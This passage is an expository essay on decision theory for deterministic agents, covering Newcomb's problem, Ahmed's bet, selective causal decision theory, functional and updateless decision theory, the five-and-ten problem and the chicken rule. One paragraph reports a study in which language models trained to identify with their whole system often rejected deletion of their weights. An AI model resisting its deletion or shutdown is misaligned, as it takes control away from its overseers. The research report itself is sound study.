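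To distinguish a person from their decision algorithm, Soares imagined a predictor, Omicron, that can foresee whether you will take one box but not what you would draw if someone handed you a pen. Omicron's model can contain your decision algorithm for simple problems, but not the person who is feeling the wind on their face. Soares therefore denied that he, as a whole person, controls the past. He held that "The Algorithm", which Omicron examined and which he also follows, controls the contents of the box. He compared himself to a longer calculation that includes a shorter one. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and then place a bet, and I later test whether 1331 is prime. My calculation includes the same check, but it would be odd to say that my whole calculation caused your bet.

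Carlsmith asked whether he controlled the algorithm's output, and Soares replied that the algorithm controlled *his* output. Like Bensinger, Soares denied that someone could escape their algorithm by swerving at the last moment. He said that anyone who thinks they can override their decision algorithm has misidentified the part of them that decides.

That secures premise 2, but only by defining the algorithm as whatever produces the decision. It also weakens premise 1, since Soares is now "wrapped around" the algorithm and not identical to it. The household robot raises the same problem. If the agent is the million lines, the predictor has modeled only part of the agent, but if the agent is the three lines, most of what the robot does is not done by the agent. Either way, both a short program and a long one output "take B only", and the two could deserve different grades, since the three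 lines might be excellent and the rest of the code very bad.

Soares conceded that the distinction between a person and their algorithm is less clear when the person is still deciding. Someone wavering over Newcomb's problem draws on their personality and on arguments they have just heard, so much more of them is involved in the decision. For such a person, he was willing to treat "them" and "their algorithm" as nearly synonymous.

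A commenter extended this point to a case where Omicron knows what each decision theory recommends but can't tell which theory you will adopt. The part of you that chooses a theory is then outside her model, so her prediction gives it no incentive to choose one-boxing. According to another reply, an agent may not have a single decision algorithm with a fixed boundary. How much information is built into the algorithm, and how much it receives as input, may depend on whom the agent is trying to coordinate with. On this proposal, the agents build the relevant algorithm from what they know about each other, and it doesn't belong to any one of them.

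### Weights, prompts and random numbers

Language models raise the same question in a practical form. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers fixed by its training, and it produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one at random. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the software adds up the probabilities in order and stops at the first token that brings the total above a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.7 and "both" a probability of 0.3. If the random number is 0.65, it answers "B", and if it is 0.8, the model answers "both".

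The weights and prompt are the same in both cases, so they alone don't determine the act. Premise 3, that no other output is possible, can still hold if the input includes the state of the random-number generator and anything else that varies in the system running the model. But few people would count a good random number as part of a good decision procedure. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the same weights and prompt can produce either.

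It isn't obvious that the weights are the agent. Someone copying an agent could copy the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asks whether seventeen running instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires.

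There is some evidence that the conversation matters. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reasoned about whether a player in a hidden-role game was the Werewolf. The researchers sampled five separate lines of reasoning about a single case, then asked for further judgments. Evidence from the same instance (the weights together with a particular text) generally improved predictions, sometimes substantially. This supports including the text when identifying the agent, at least for predicting what it will do.

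Asking the models is less useful, because training can change their answers. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares models trained to identify with their weights, with a single instance, or with the whole system of weights, tools, access and memory. Models trained to identify with the whole system rejected the deletion of their weights in 19–70% of responses. For four of the five models tested, this rate was lower than when the same model was trained to identify with its weights alone.

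## If a program could not have acted otherwise, can its act still be wrong?

Under premise 3 of the identity argument, an agent can produce only one output once everything that affects the run counts as input, whether the agent is code, weights or a whole conversation. Conclusion (b), that the agent had no alternative, seems to follow. If the three-line program couldn't have taken both boxes, it sounds odd to say that it should have. We might then stop judging the output and judge only the program, which would lead from (b) to conclusion (c), that an act has no grade separate from its program's.

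### Garfinkel's question to Bensinger

In his 2019 exchange with Garfinkel, Bensinger accused defenders of two-boxing of forgetting that they are deterministic processes. Garfinkel tried to work out how this could count against two-boxing. Suppose an agent runs P_UDT, the procedure that outputs whatever R_UDT counts as rational. It takes the fortune in one transparent box and leaves the money in the other. People who accept R_CDT say it should have taken both. The objection would then be that the agent could not have taken both, because the state of the world had settled its choice before it entered the room, and so there is no relevant sense in which it should have.

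Garfinkel asked whether this was what Bensinger meant, and objected that the argument would count against all claims about what agents should do, including R_UDT. An agent running P_CDT could not have one-boxed, so by the same reasoning nobody could say that it should have. The argument would therefore give no reason to prefer one criterion to another.

He added that the same reasoning applies to the people who build programs. When engineers choose a design, only one choice is physically consistent with the state of the world at that moment. If that makes it senseless to criticize what a program does, it also makes it senseless to criticize the engineers for installing it. The step from (b) to (c) works only if the choice of program can be criticized and the program's acts cannot, and determinism gives no reason to treat them differently.

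Bensinger replied that he did not endorse the argument. He said that agents following FDT, CDT and EDT all face a decision in Newcomb's problem, even though each can decide in only one way, and that it would be odd to say a decision stops being a decision because something determines it. On his account, deliberation determines the one possible decision, and both options seem open to the agent until it finishes deliberating because it doesn't yet know the result. He said that someone wondering whether to follow P_FDT or P_CDT is also going through a deterministic process, and makes a real decision in the same sense that the chosen program will.

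*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likewise holds that a good decision process should be deterministic, although the agent does not know its output in advance. Even in games where the best strategy is to flip a coin, the process deterministically outputs "flip a coin", and only the result of the flip is random.

Bensinger thought that if the predictor never errs, no agent can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. But CDT's case for two-boxing compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and $1,000 with nothing, so it relies on two outcomes that the description of the problem excludes. He thought agents should not try to achieve such outcomes.

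Garfinkel replied with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor never errs about what the agent will actually do, it is also impossible for the agent to take only the first box when that box is empty. An agent takes both boxes only when the first is empty, so if it shouldn't aim at the impossible, two-boxing is never irrational in this problem. Garfinkel assumed Bensinger would not want to say that. A ban on aiming at impossible outcomes therefore doesn't by itself favor R_UDT over R_CDT.

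### "Ought" and "can"

The argument Garfinkel reconstructed depends on the principle philosophers call "ought implies can", meaning that someone ought to do something only if they are able to do it. If somebody ties a lifeguard to a chair, the lifeguard does nothing wrong by failing to save a drowning child. The principle is plausible, but "able" can mean different things.

On a strict reading, an agent can do only what its exact program and input allow. This would excuse every program from every criticism. It would also make praise empty, because each output would be the best available option simply by being the only one. Conclusion (d), that whatever the best program outputs is right, would be true, but so would the same claim about the worst program.

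Compatibilists, who think free choice can exist in a deterministic world, read "able" more loosely. On a common version, an agent could have done something if it would have done it had its deliberation ended in that choice. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) note in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that many compatibilists base abilities on counterfactuals like this or on an agent's dispositions.

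The three-line program is too simple to illustrate this, because it looks up its answer without comparing anything. This one compares the options:

```
def choose(money_in_b):
    value = {"take B only": money_in_b,
             "take both boxes": money_in_b + 1000}
    return max(value, key=value.get)
```

If box B visibly contains $1,000,000, the program returns "take both boxes". On the strict reading, it could not have done anything else, but on the compatibilist reading it could have taken only B, because it would have returned "take B only" if that option had had the higher value. If someone welds the robot's gripper to both boxes, the robot will take both regardless of which option has the higher value, so it cannot take only B on either reading. The compatibilist reading therefore distinguishes the welded robot from the working one, and the strict reading does not.

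With the same input, the comparison could not have come out differently, since 1,001,000 is greater than 1,000,000 in every possible world. The condition "if that option had come out with the higher value" therefore seems to describe a case in which arithmetic is different. With a physical machine, an engineer can create such a case without changing arithmetic. The engineer pauses the run, swaps the two stored values, lets it continue, and watches the robot leave box A behind. A skeptic may object that a run with altered values is no longer a run of that program. A further problem is how a program can itself reason about options it will not take.

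On the compatibilist reading, the program could have taken only B, but that does not make it wrong to take both. Its output is right under R_CDT and wrong under R_UDT. The compatibilist reading means only that both verdicts make sense.

Even on the strict reading of "ought implies can", we can grade a program's output. The calculator with one faulty sum could not have displayed anything but 7335, and 7335 is still the wrong answer. A bad choice, unlike a bad sum, is bad by comparison with other options, but we can compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 without settling which of them the program could have obtained. Someone who accepts the strict reading has to stop saying "the program ought to have done otherwise" but can still say "its output was worse than the other one". That is a judgment of the output, so (c) doesn't follow even on the strict reading.

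### A bet on the past

Determinism also causes a problem for decision theory that is unrelated to blame or excuses. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory Is False*, argued that causal decision theory can recommend a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win. In his best-known example, from 2014, you must take one of two bets on a proposition, P, which is true if and only if the past state of the world makes you choose Bet 2.

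| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

You can't affect the past, so CDT uses the same probability for P, call it p, in evaluating both bets:

- Bet 1: 10p − 1(1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: 1p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends it. But suppose you are certain that the past determines your choice. If you take Bet 1, the past did not cause you to take Bet 2, so P is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1. The $10 win and the $10 loss cannot happen. EDT takes into account what each choice would indicate about P, so it recommends Bet 2.

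The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. Many philosophers who would take both boxes still agree with Ahmed about the bet, so they need to find a difference between the two cases.

To adapt the case to programs, we can let P be the proposition that this program returns "Bet 2" when asked to choose a bet. If the program runs CDT, it treats P as beyond its influence, because the programmer finished the code yesterday. It therefore returns "Bet 1", which makes P false, and loses $1. The same program might handle every ordinary bet perfectly. Anyone who shares Ahmed's judgment about the bet will call this output a mistake, and the fact that the program could not have returned anything else does not excuse it.

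### Is it a decision at all?

Some causal decision theorists accept Bet 1. Others deny that the case involves a decision. In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce wrote that in such a case the agent "could not have done otherwise, and perforce, could not have done better". This resembles the argument that Bensinger disowned, but Joyce applies it only where the payoffs depend on a proposition that settles the choice. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, you can consider just "rain" and "no rain", neither of which determines your choice. In Ahmed's case you have to consider possibilities that determine your choice.

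Sandgren and Williamson reply that caring about whether the past determines your choice should not change whether you have one. If determinism is true, something determines your choice about the umbrella too. They also describe a case in which good advice seems possible. There are three hypotheses about the past, and each settles which act the agent will perform:

| | P (settles A2) | Q (settles A1) | R (settles A1) |
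|---|---|---|---|
| Act A1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Act A2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Ian is practically certain of R, and Barbara is practically certain of Q. Both expect to perform A1, which would almost certainly gain Ian 200 and lose Barbara 100. Sandgren and Williamson say that Ian should perform A1 and Barbara should perform A2. If Barbara is right about the past, she will perform A1 and so act wrongly, even though the past had settled what she would do. Joyce would deny that Barbara faces a real decision, but then he has no advice for her, even though she and Ian disagree about the very thing that should matter to their choices.

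### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson propose selective causal decision theory. An agent first discards any combination of an act and a past that she knows would break the laws of nature. She then recalculates her probabilities for each act without the discarded combinations and applies CDT to the rest. In Ahmed's bet, she discards the $10 win and the $10 loss. This leaves Bet 1 worth −$1 and Bet 2 worth $1, so she takes Bet 2.

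Another of their examples shows what can go wrong without this step. Simone is 99% confident of H, a proposition about the past. Someone offers her a bet that wins her a $10,000 car if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she also knows that H, together with the laws of nature, implies that she will not bet. With her initial probabilities, the bet's expected value under CDT is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Yet if she bets, the laws imply that H is false, so she will lose $10. Under selective CDT, she should refuse.

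The theory recommends two-boxing in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, because no law prevents the predictor from making a mistake. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) accepts that the theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and allows for decisions that the past determines, but doubts that it can recommend two-boxing in every version of the problem.

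In one troublesome version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the past and the laws of nature guarantee a correct prediction. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then break the laws, and so would taking one box and finding it empty. If she discards both outcomes, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. A deterministic program is close to this situation when the predictor runs an exact copy of it on the same input, with reliable hardware.

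Sandgren and Williamson also consider how sure the agent must be that an outcome breaks the laws before she may discard it. The rule could require certainty, enough confidence, or knowledge, and they do not choose among the three. Suppose she is only 99% confident that the past determines which bet she takes. If the rule requires certainty, she keeps all four outcomes and takes Bet 1, though she will almost certainly lose $1. A confidence threshold avoids this, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary.

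### What would have been different?

Other replies concern what would have been true if the agent had acted differently. *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara 2024) explains that the classic version of CDT relies on such claims, and that determinism makes them awkward. On the standard theory, if your choice had been different, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) proposes a theory that avoids both results, and uses it to answer Ahmed.

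One might instead say that, had you acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been slightly different. CDT would then recommend Bet 2, since P would have been true if you had taken it. But Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. The new bet is on whether yesterday's state, as it actually was, determines that you take Bet 2. Even if yesterday would have been different had you acted differently, the facts about how it actually was would not change. CDT therefore uses the same probability for both bets again and recommends Bet 1.

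Kment's solution is to hold fixed everything that the decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. The agent then evaluates each act assuming that it is compatible with those facts. Kment shows that an agent who does this follows evidential decision theory if she is certain that such facts determine her choice, and causal decision theory if she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two.

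This gives Ahmed's answer about the bet, but it also abandons much of the usual case for two-boxing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, EDT favors one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favors two-boxing by $1,000. If the weights are the same for both acts, and the predictor is equally reliable whether or not the past determines the choice, one-boxing wins once the weight on EDT exceeds about one in 980. The agent will therefore two-box only if it is nearly certain that nothing beyond its influence determines its choice. An agent that knows it is a deterministic program will take only the opaque box.

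### Elga's dilemma and Fusco's reply

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that causal decision theorists face a dilemma even without Ahmed's exact bet. He describes two cases in which you either raise your hand or keep it down. In the first, raising your hand is a bet that D, a deterministic theory of physics, is true, and keeping it down is a bet that D is false. The stakes are equal and you are confident of D, so it seems that you should raise your hand. In the second, H is the proposition that the past was in a state which, if D is true, leads you to raise your hand. You get $1,000,000 if H is true, and an extra $1,000 if you keep your hand down. This is a Newcomb problem, and causal decision theory recommends keeping your hand down.

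Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it evaluates acts by supposing that you perform them, starts from the same probabilities in both cases, and gives no probability to impossible combinations. Write R(...) for a probability on the supposition that you raise your hand, and K(...) for a probability on the supposition that you keep it down. Then, with the steps slightly rearranged:

K(D is false) ≥ K(H) ≥ R(H) ≥ R(D is true) > K(D is false)

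The first step holds because if H is true and you keep your hand down, D must be false. The second is needed to recommend keeping your hand down however small the extra payment is. The third holds because if D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true. The last is needed to recommend betting on D. Together they imply that K(D is false) is greater than itself, which is impossible.

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) defends CDT by rejecting the assumption that the same probabilities apply in both cases. Fusco treats the laws of nature as a very accurate predictor. She uses Brian Skyrms's version of CDT, in which an agent's probabilities can change during deliberation, because becoming more inclined toward an act gives the agent evidence about what the predictor forecast. Since the two cases have different payoffs, deliberation can lead to different probabilities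 in each, and the chain above no longer holds.

This is a promising way to keep both of Elga's answers, but it doesn't by itself help with Ahmed's bet. Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whatever the probability of P, so CDT will prefer Bet 1 however that probability changes during deliberation.

### Knowing that something settles the choice, and knowing what it settles

Suppose the three-line program faces the transparent Newcomb problem, with a predictor that errs 1% of the time. Suppose also that an agent in this situation is certain that its code and input determine its choice, but has not yet worked out which choice that is. On Kment's account, the agent should follow EDT, which recommends taking both boxes when the million is already visible. Selective CDT gives the same recommendation, because no law prevents the agent from taking both. So the three-line program's output would still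 be a mistake under two theories designed for agents that accept determinism.

The verdict changes if the agent knows that the past and the laws of nature guarantee a correct prediction. On seeing the million, the agent can then infer that it won't take box A. Selective CDT rules out the combination of a full box B and taking both boxes, so the only act it permits is taking box B alone.

It matters here that the agent knows which act the facts exclude. Sandgren and Williamson point out that most people who believe in determinism know only that some of the outcomes they are considering would break the laws of nature, not which ones, so they have no reason to discard any. They would therefore make the same choices under selective CDT as under ordinary CDT.

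## What does a program have to work out while it is deciding?

A program that holds a complete copy of its own source code may still have to compute what it will return, just as someone who knows the rules of addition still has to work out 6288 + 1048. If the program decides by comparing options, it computes its output by estimating what each option would lead to and picking the best.

This suggests a reply to the identity argument. Even if the agent is its program and only one output is possible, the program still has to work out which of the outputs it might return is best. That is the act-level question, and showing that the program is good wouldn't answer it. Dai made much the same point when he said that "Run S" doesn't answer the question of what S should return.

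The reply covers only programs that deliberate. The three-line program doesn't, because it looks up its answer without comparing options, but the program in the previous section that calculates a value for each option does. To compare its options, a program has to suppose that it returns each of them, and all but one of those suppositions are logically impossible. Most of the technical work on deliberating programs is about how to reason from an impossible supposition without reaching absurd conclusions.

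### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as two formulas of nearly the same form. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

CDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximizes E(V if do(Act = a) and Observation = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximizes E(V if do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The agent's probabilities |
| G | A graph of what depends on what: causes only for CDT, logical connections as well for FDT |
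| x | What the agent has observed |
| a | One of the options |
| V | How valuable the outcome is to the agent |
| E(V if ...) | The average value the agent expects on that supposition |
| do(...) | Set one variable by hand, recalculate whatever depends on it according to G, and leave everything else alone |
| "FDT(P, G, x)" | A variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of this same formula on these inputs |

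In the second formula, FDT(P, G, x) is the agent's choice on the left and, in quotation marks on the right, the name of an unknown quantity. The agent can use the name without knowing the value, much as we can write "let n be the number of coins in the jar" before counting them. The self-reference is harmless because programmers have a standard technique, called quining, for writing programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

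The formula ranks outputs. It tries each a as the value of the same function and returns the a that does best. Yudkowsky and Soares also considered a variant that would rank decision functions instead. An agent using it would go through a list of other functions, work out how well it would do with each, and copy the best. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modeled the function the agent really uses, the one that goes through the list. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved like the candidate. It would still be supposing that its own function returns something it doesn't, so a program that ranks procedures still has to work out what would follow from different outputs.

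The two formulas also treat observations differently. An agent following CDT adds what it has seen to its beliefs, whereas an agent following FDT uses the observation only to identify which variable to set. When the FDT agent sees that box B is full, it sets the variable for its output on the input "box B is full", and the predictor's forecast depends on that variable. If the agent would take both boxes on finding B empty, then it compares the averages calculated earlier, $990,010 and $11,000, even though it can already see the million.

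### What changes along with the output

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate the difference between CDT and this kind of reasoning with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program knows that the other is a copy of it. They cannot communicate, and each gets these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
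| Program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Program defects | 3 | 1 |

CDT varies one program's act and holds the copy's act fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so CDT recommends defecting. FDT varies the output of the computation that both programs run. If the output is "cooperate", each program gets 2, and if it is "defect", each gets 1, so FDT recommends cooperating.

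The other player doesn't have to be an exact copy. Suppose it does what the program does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Then cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

FDT doesn't extend this treatment to every correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to the smoking lesion, a standard problem set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A lesion in the arteries makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. An agent following the standard version of EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An agent following FDT smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function.

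Cases where the predictor uses cruder methods are less clear. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) observes that CDT considers worlds that differ only in the future, while FDT considers worlds that may also differ in the past. It describes a predictor who never examines the agent and forecasts from what earlier participants did. Because those participants also had decision functions, an agent following FDT might imagine that they had chosen differently. The paper argues that taking both boxes is correct when a prediction is based on the category someone belongs to. It finds that FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's thinking, and leaves open whether FDT is ever right for predictions between these two kinds.

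An agent following FDT needs the graph G to settle such cases, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for constructing one, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. CDT has a milder version of the same difficulty because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, a sufficiently detailed description of a computer contains transistors but no single item called "the act".

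### Choosing by searching for proofs

If the agent's environment is itself a program, there is a way to do without the graph. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that relies on formal proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, in which statements about programs can also be written. The procedure receives the code of the agent and of its environment, and then:

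1. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. It takes the best outcome and goes through the available policies. For each one, it asks whether the axioms prove "if the agent's program returns this policy, the environment produces this outcome".
3. As soon as the answer is yes, it returns that policy.
4. If no policy passes, it repeats the search with the next-best outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns the policy that comes first in alphabetical order.

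A proof about what the environment does must account for every place in it where the agent's program runs, so the procedure does not need to be given the locations of the agent's copies.

One of their examples is a blackmail case. An AI has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher has its code and can predict it perfectly. He has written a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The possible outcomes for the AI, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150.

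The procedure begins with 0 and tries the policy "pay". There is no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. The procedure then tries "refuse". The researcher's prediction runs the same program, so if the program returns "refuse", he predicts a refusal and does not release the virus. This follows from the axioms, so the procedure returns "refuse". CDT recommends paying once the virus is out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

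No computer could carry out the full search, because it requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, and hence whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to provide a practical method. The procedure also has trouble when outcomes depend on chance, or when the axioms are too weak to prove what it needs.

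### The five-and-ten problem

A similar procedure can fail at an easy choice. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to one amount and taking $10 leads to a smaller amount. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

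One would expect it to find no such proof. But given enough time, it always takes the $5. Let T be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose that T is provable. The agent will then find a proof and take the $5.
2. In that case, the first half of T is true, because taking $5 does yield $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever comes after it.
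3. So if T is provable, T is true. The axioms can prove this, since the first two steps use only the code of the agent and its environment.
4. It follows by Löb's theorem that T is provable.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of T and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is about what systems like Peano arithmetic can prove regarding their own proofs. With □T for "T is provable", it says:

□(□T → T) → □T

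By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that T is true if provable, then it can prove T. This is surprising because we would normally expect to have to find the proof of T first. The theorem doesn't help with most unproved statements, because the system can't prove that a proof would guarantee their truth. It can prove this for T because the agent would respond to a proof of T by taking the $5, which makes T true.

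Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it proves that it would get nothing by taking it, which is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More thought won't help, since every step is valid. The output is still a mistake, as we can see by comparing the two bills, although the agent's own comparison went wrong.

This can happen only if the agent knows a good deal about itself. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines an agent that looks for the payoff of each option separately. To reach the bad conclusion, the agent must know that its search would find any proof of "if I take $10, I get $0" before a proof with a different amount. An agent without that kind of information can't complete the argument. If every agent could, the same reasoning would prove that the agent takes the $10, and the axioms would be inconsistent.

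Looking for the shortest proofs first works in the simple case, because it is easy to show that taking $10 yields $10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. If the environment is a more complicated program that pays the same amounts, the proof that taking $10 yields $10 becomes longer, and the agent may find a spurious proof first.

Another suggestion is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, since no program can be sure that its hardware will work. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it expects that an agent with damaged circuits would do many harmful things. It therefore keeps left, even if there is nothing wrong with the path on the right. The uncertainty lets the agent estimate the outcome of going right, but the estimate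 has little to do with what would happen if it simply chose to go right.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that stops the agent from proving beforehand that it will not take an option. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev set it out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent follows three steps:

1. If the axioms prove that it will not take some option, it takes that option immediately.
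2. Otherwise, for each option, it finds a payoff such that the axioms prove "if I take this option, I get this payoff".
3. It takes the option with the highest payoff.

The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent finds a proof that it won't take the $10, it takes the $10. The axioms would then have proved something false, so if they prove only truths, no such proof exists and the agent never has to carry out this step. There is also no proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The axioms do prove that taking the $10 yields $10, and the two statements together would imply that the agent won't take it.

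Slepnev uses the same reasoning to show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The environment's code is enough to prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If the axioms also proved that one-boxing yields, say, $42, they would imply that the agent doesn't one-box, and the agent would then one-box. The environment is deterministic and includes the agent, but the agent's axioms cannot settle its choice before it has compared the options.

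According to Benson-Tilsen, something like this is unavoidable for the simple agents he studies, which go through the possible payoffs for each option and stop at the first one they can prove. He shows that the only search strategy that guarantees the best result is to start with the highest possible payoff for every option. If the axioms proved that such an agent would reject an option, the agent would assign that option the top payoff and take it, contradicting the proof. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure has much the same protection when it evaluates itself, because it also starts with the best outcome.

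The chicken rule no longer protects the procedure when it evaluates some other program. Suppose the options are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and a program always returns Low. The axioms prove that the program doesn't return Med, so they also prove "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the procedure tries Med before High, it will name Med as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder what it means to ask what would happen if this program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. Anyone who grades another program's output by this method has the same problem. The chicken rule helps an agent while it is deciding, but it doesn't give a general account of what would have happened if a program had returned something else.

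Even an agent that follows the rule can go wrong when its payoff depends on what the axioms prove about it. Suppose it must choose between a $5 bill and an envelope that contains $10, unless the axioms prove that the agent won't take the envelope, in which case it is empty. The agent would respond to such a proof by taking the envelope, so no such proof exists and the $10 is there. But the agent takes the $5, because it proves that taking the envelope yields nothing. As far as the axioms can show, it would take the envelope only if the first step required it to, and then the envelope would be empty.

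*Troll Bridge* describes a related failure. A troll will destroy a bridge if inconsistent reasoning leads the agent to cross it. The agent concludes that crossing would show its reasoning to be inconsistent, so it refuses to cross. The post calls this argument circular and compares the agent to someone who avoids smoking because it would be a sign of a lesion that causes cancer.

Benson-Tilsen has other reservations about the chicken rule. It works by limiting what the agent can know about itself, and he doesn't know whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent could immediately take any option to which it gave a probability of zero, but it may then just give those options an infinitely small probability instead.

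*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same failure in agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Their counterpart of the chicken rule is exploration, which means occasionally taking an option they would normally reject. Demski and Garrabrant explain why what the agents learn this way can mislead them. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's code. A single unpredictable theft might do the applicant no harm, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant whose policy was to steal.

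### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time. Earlier research used agents that had to prove that their actions met some criterion, and ran into serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* instead sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of UDT. This avoids the Löbian obstacle to trust between an agent and its later versions, but probabilities alone don't solve the five-and-ten problem.

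*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with agents that are part of the environment they are learning about. To work out what would happen if one player changed its behavior, game theorists usually assume that the other players' policies would stay the same. The paper points out that this can be wrong when the policies are related, for example because the players are genetic kin or because a designer has made a program play against itself. It specifies which relations are possible and uses them to calculate how others would respond if an agent did something it never actually does. This makes the supposition precise, but the relations are an assumption of the model, like the graph in FDT, and someone still has to decide which ones hold.

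*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, an idealized learning agent that is uncertain of its own strategy while choosing each move. The paper compares this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following. It also notes that one way of defining the value of a move would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist rather than an evidential one. Both kinds of agent could be equally ignorant of what they were about to do.

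Another proposal is to stop looking for a uniquely correct account of these suppositions. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, they are subjective, like probabilities, and only have to meet a few coherence requirements. An agent may then expect crossing the troll's bridge to go well even if it can prove "if I cross, something bad happens", because its expectations about crossing don't have to follow from that kind of "if" statement. This blocks the bad argument, but it also means two coherent agents could disagree about what an option would lead to without either being wrong.

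### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should not include probabilities for the agent's own options, and Isaac Levi defended the related claim that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. On their view, someone who is deciding whether to take the $10 can't at the same time think there is a 70% chance they will take it.

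One argument against assigning probabilities to your own choices while deciding is that you need to know how good each option would be, not how likely you are to choose it. A second is that betting odds, which often measure how confident people are, can't measure their confidence about their own acts, because someone offered such a bet can perform the act and collect. Levi also argued that if people are certain they won't do something, it is no longer an option for them. Someone who knew what was rational, and was certain of choosing rationally, would then have no irrational options left, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

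The five-and-ten problem gives this view some support, since it arises from an agent's conclusions about its own choice. EDT is especially vulnerable because if the agent is certain it won't perform an act A, the probability of a result B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), which is 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with noticing that we can make an EDT agent do anything by giving it sufficiently extreme beliefs about what it will do. CDT and FDT avoid the division by zero because they set a variable directly instead of conditioning on the act.

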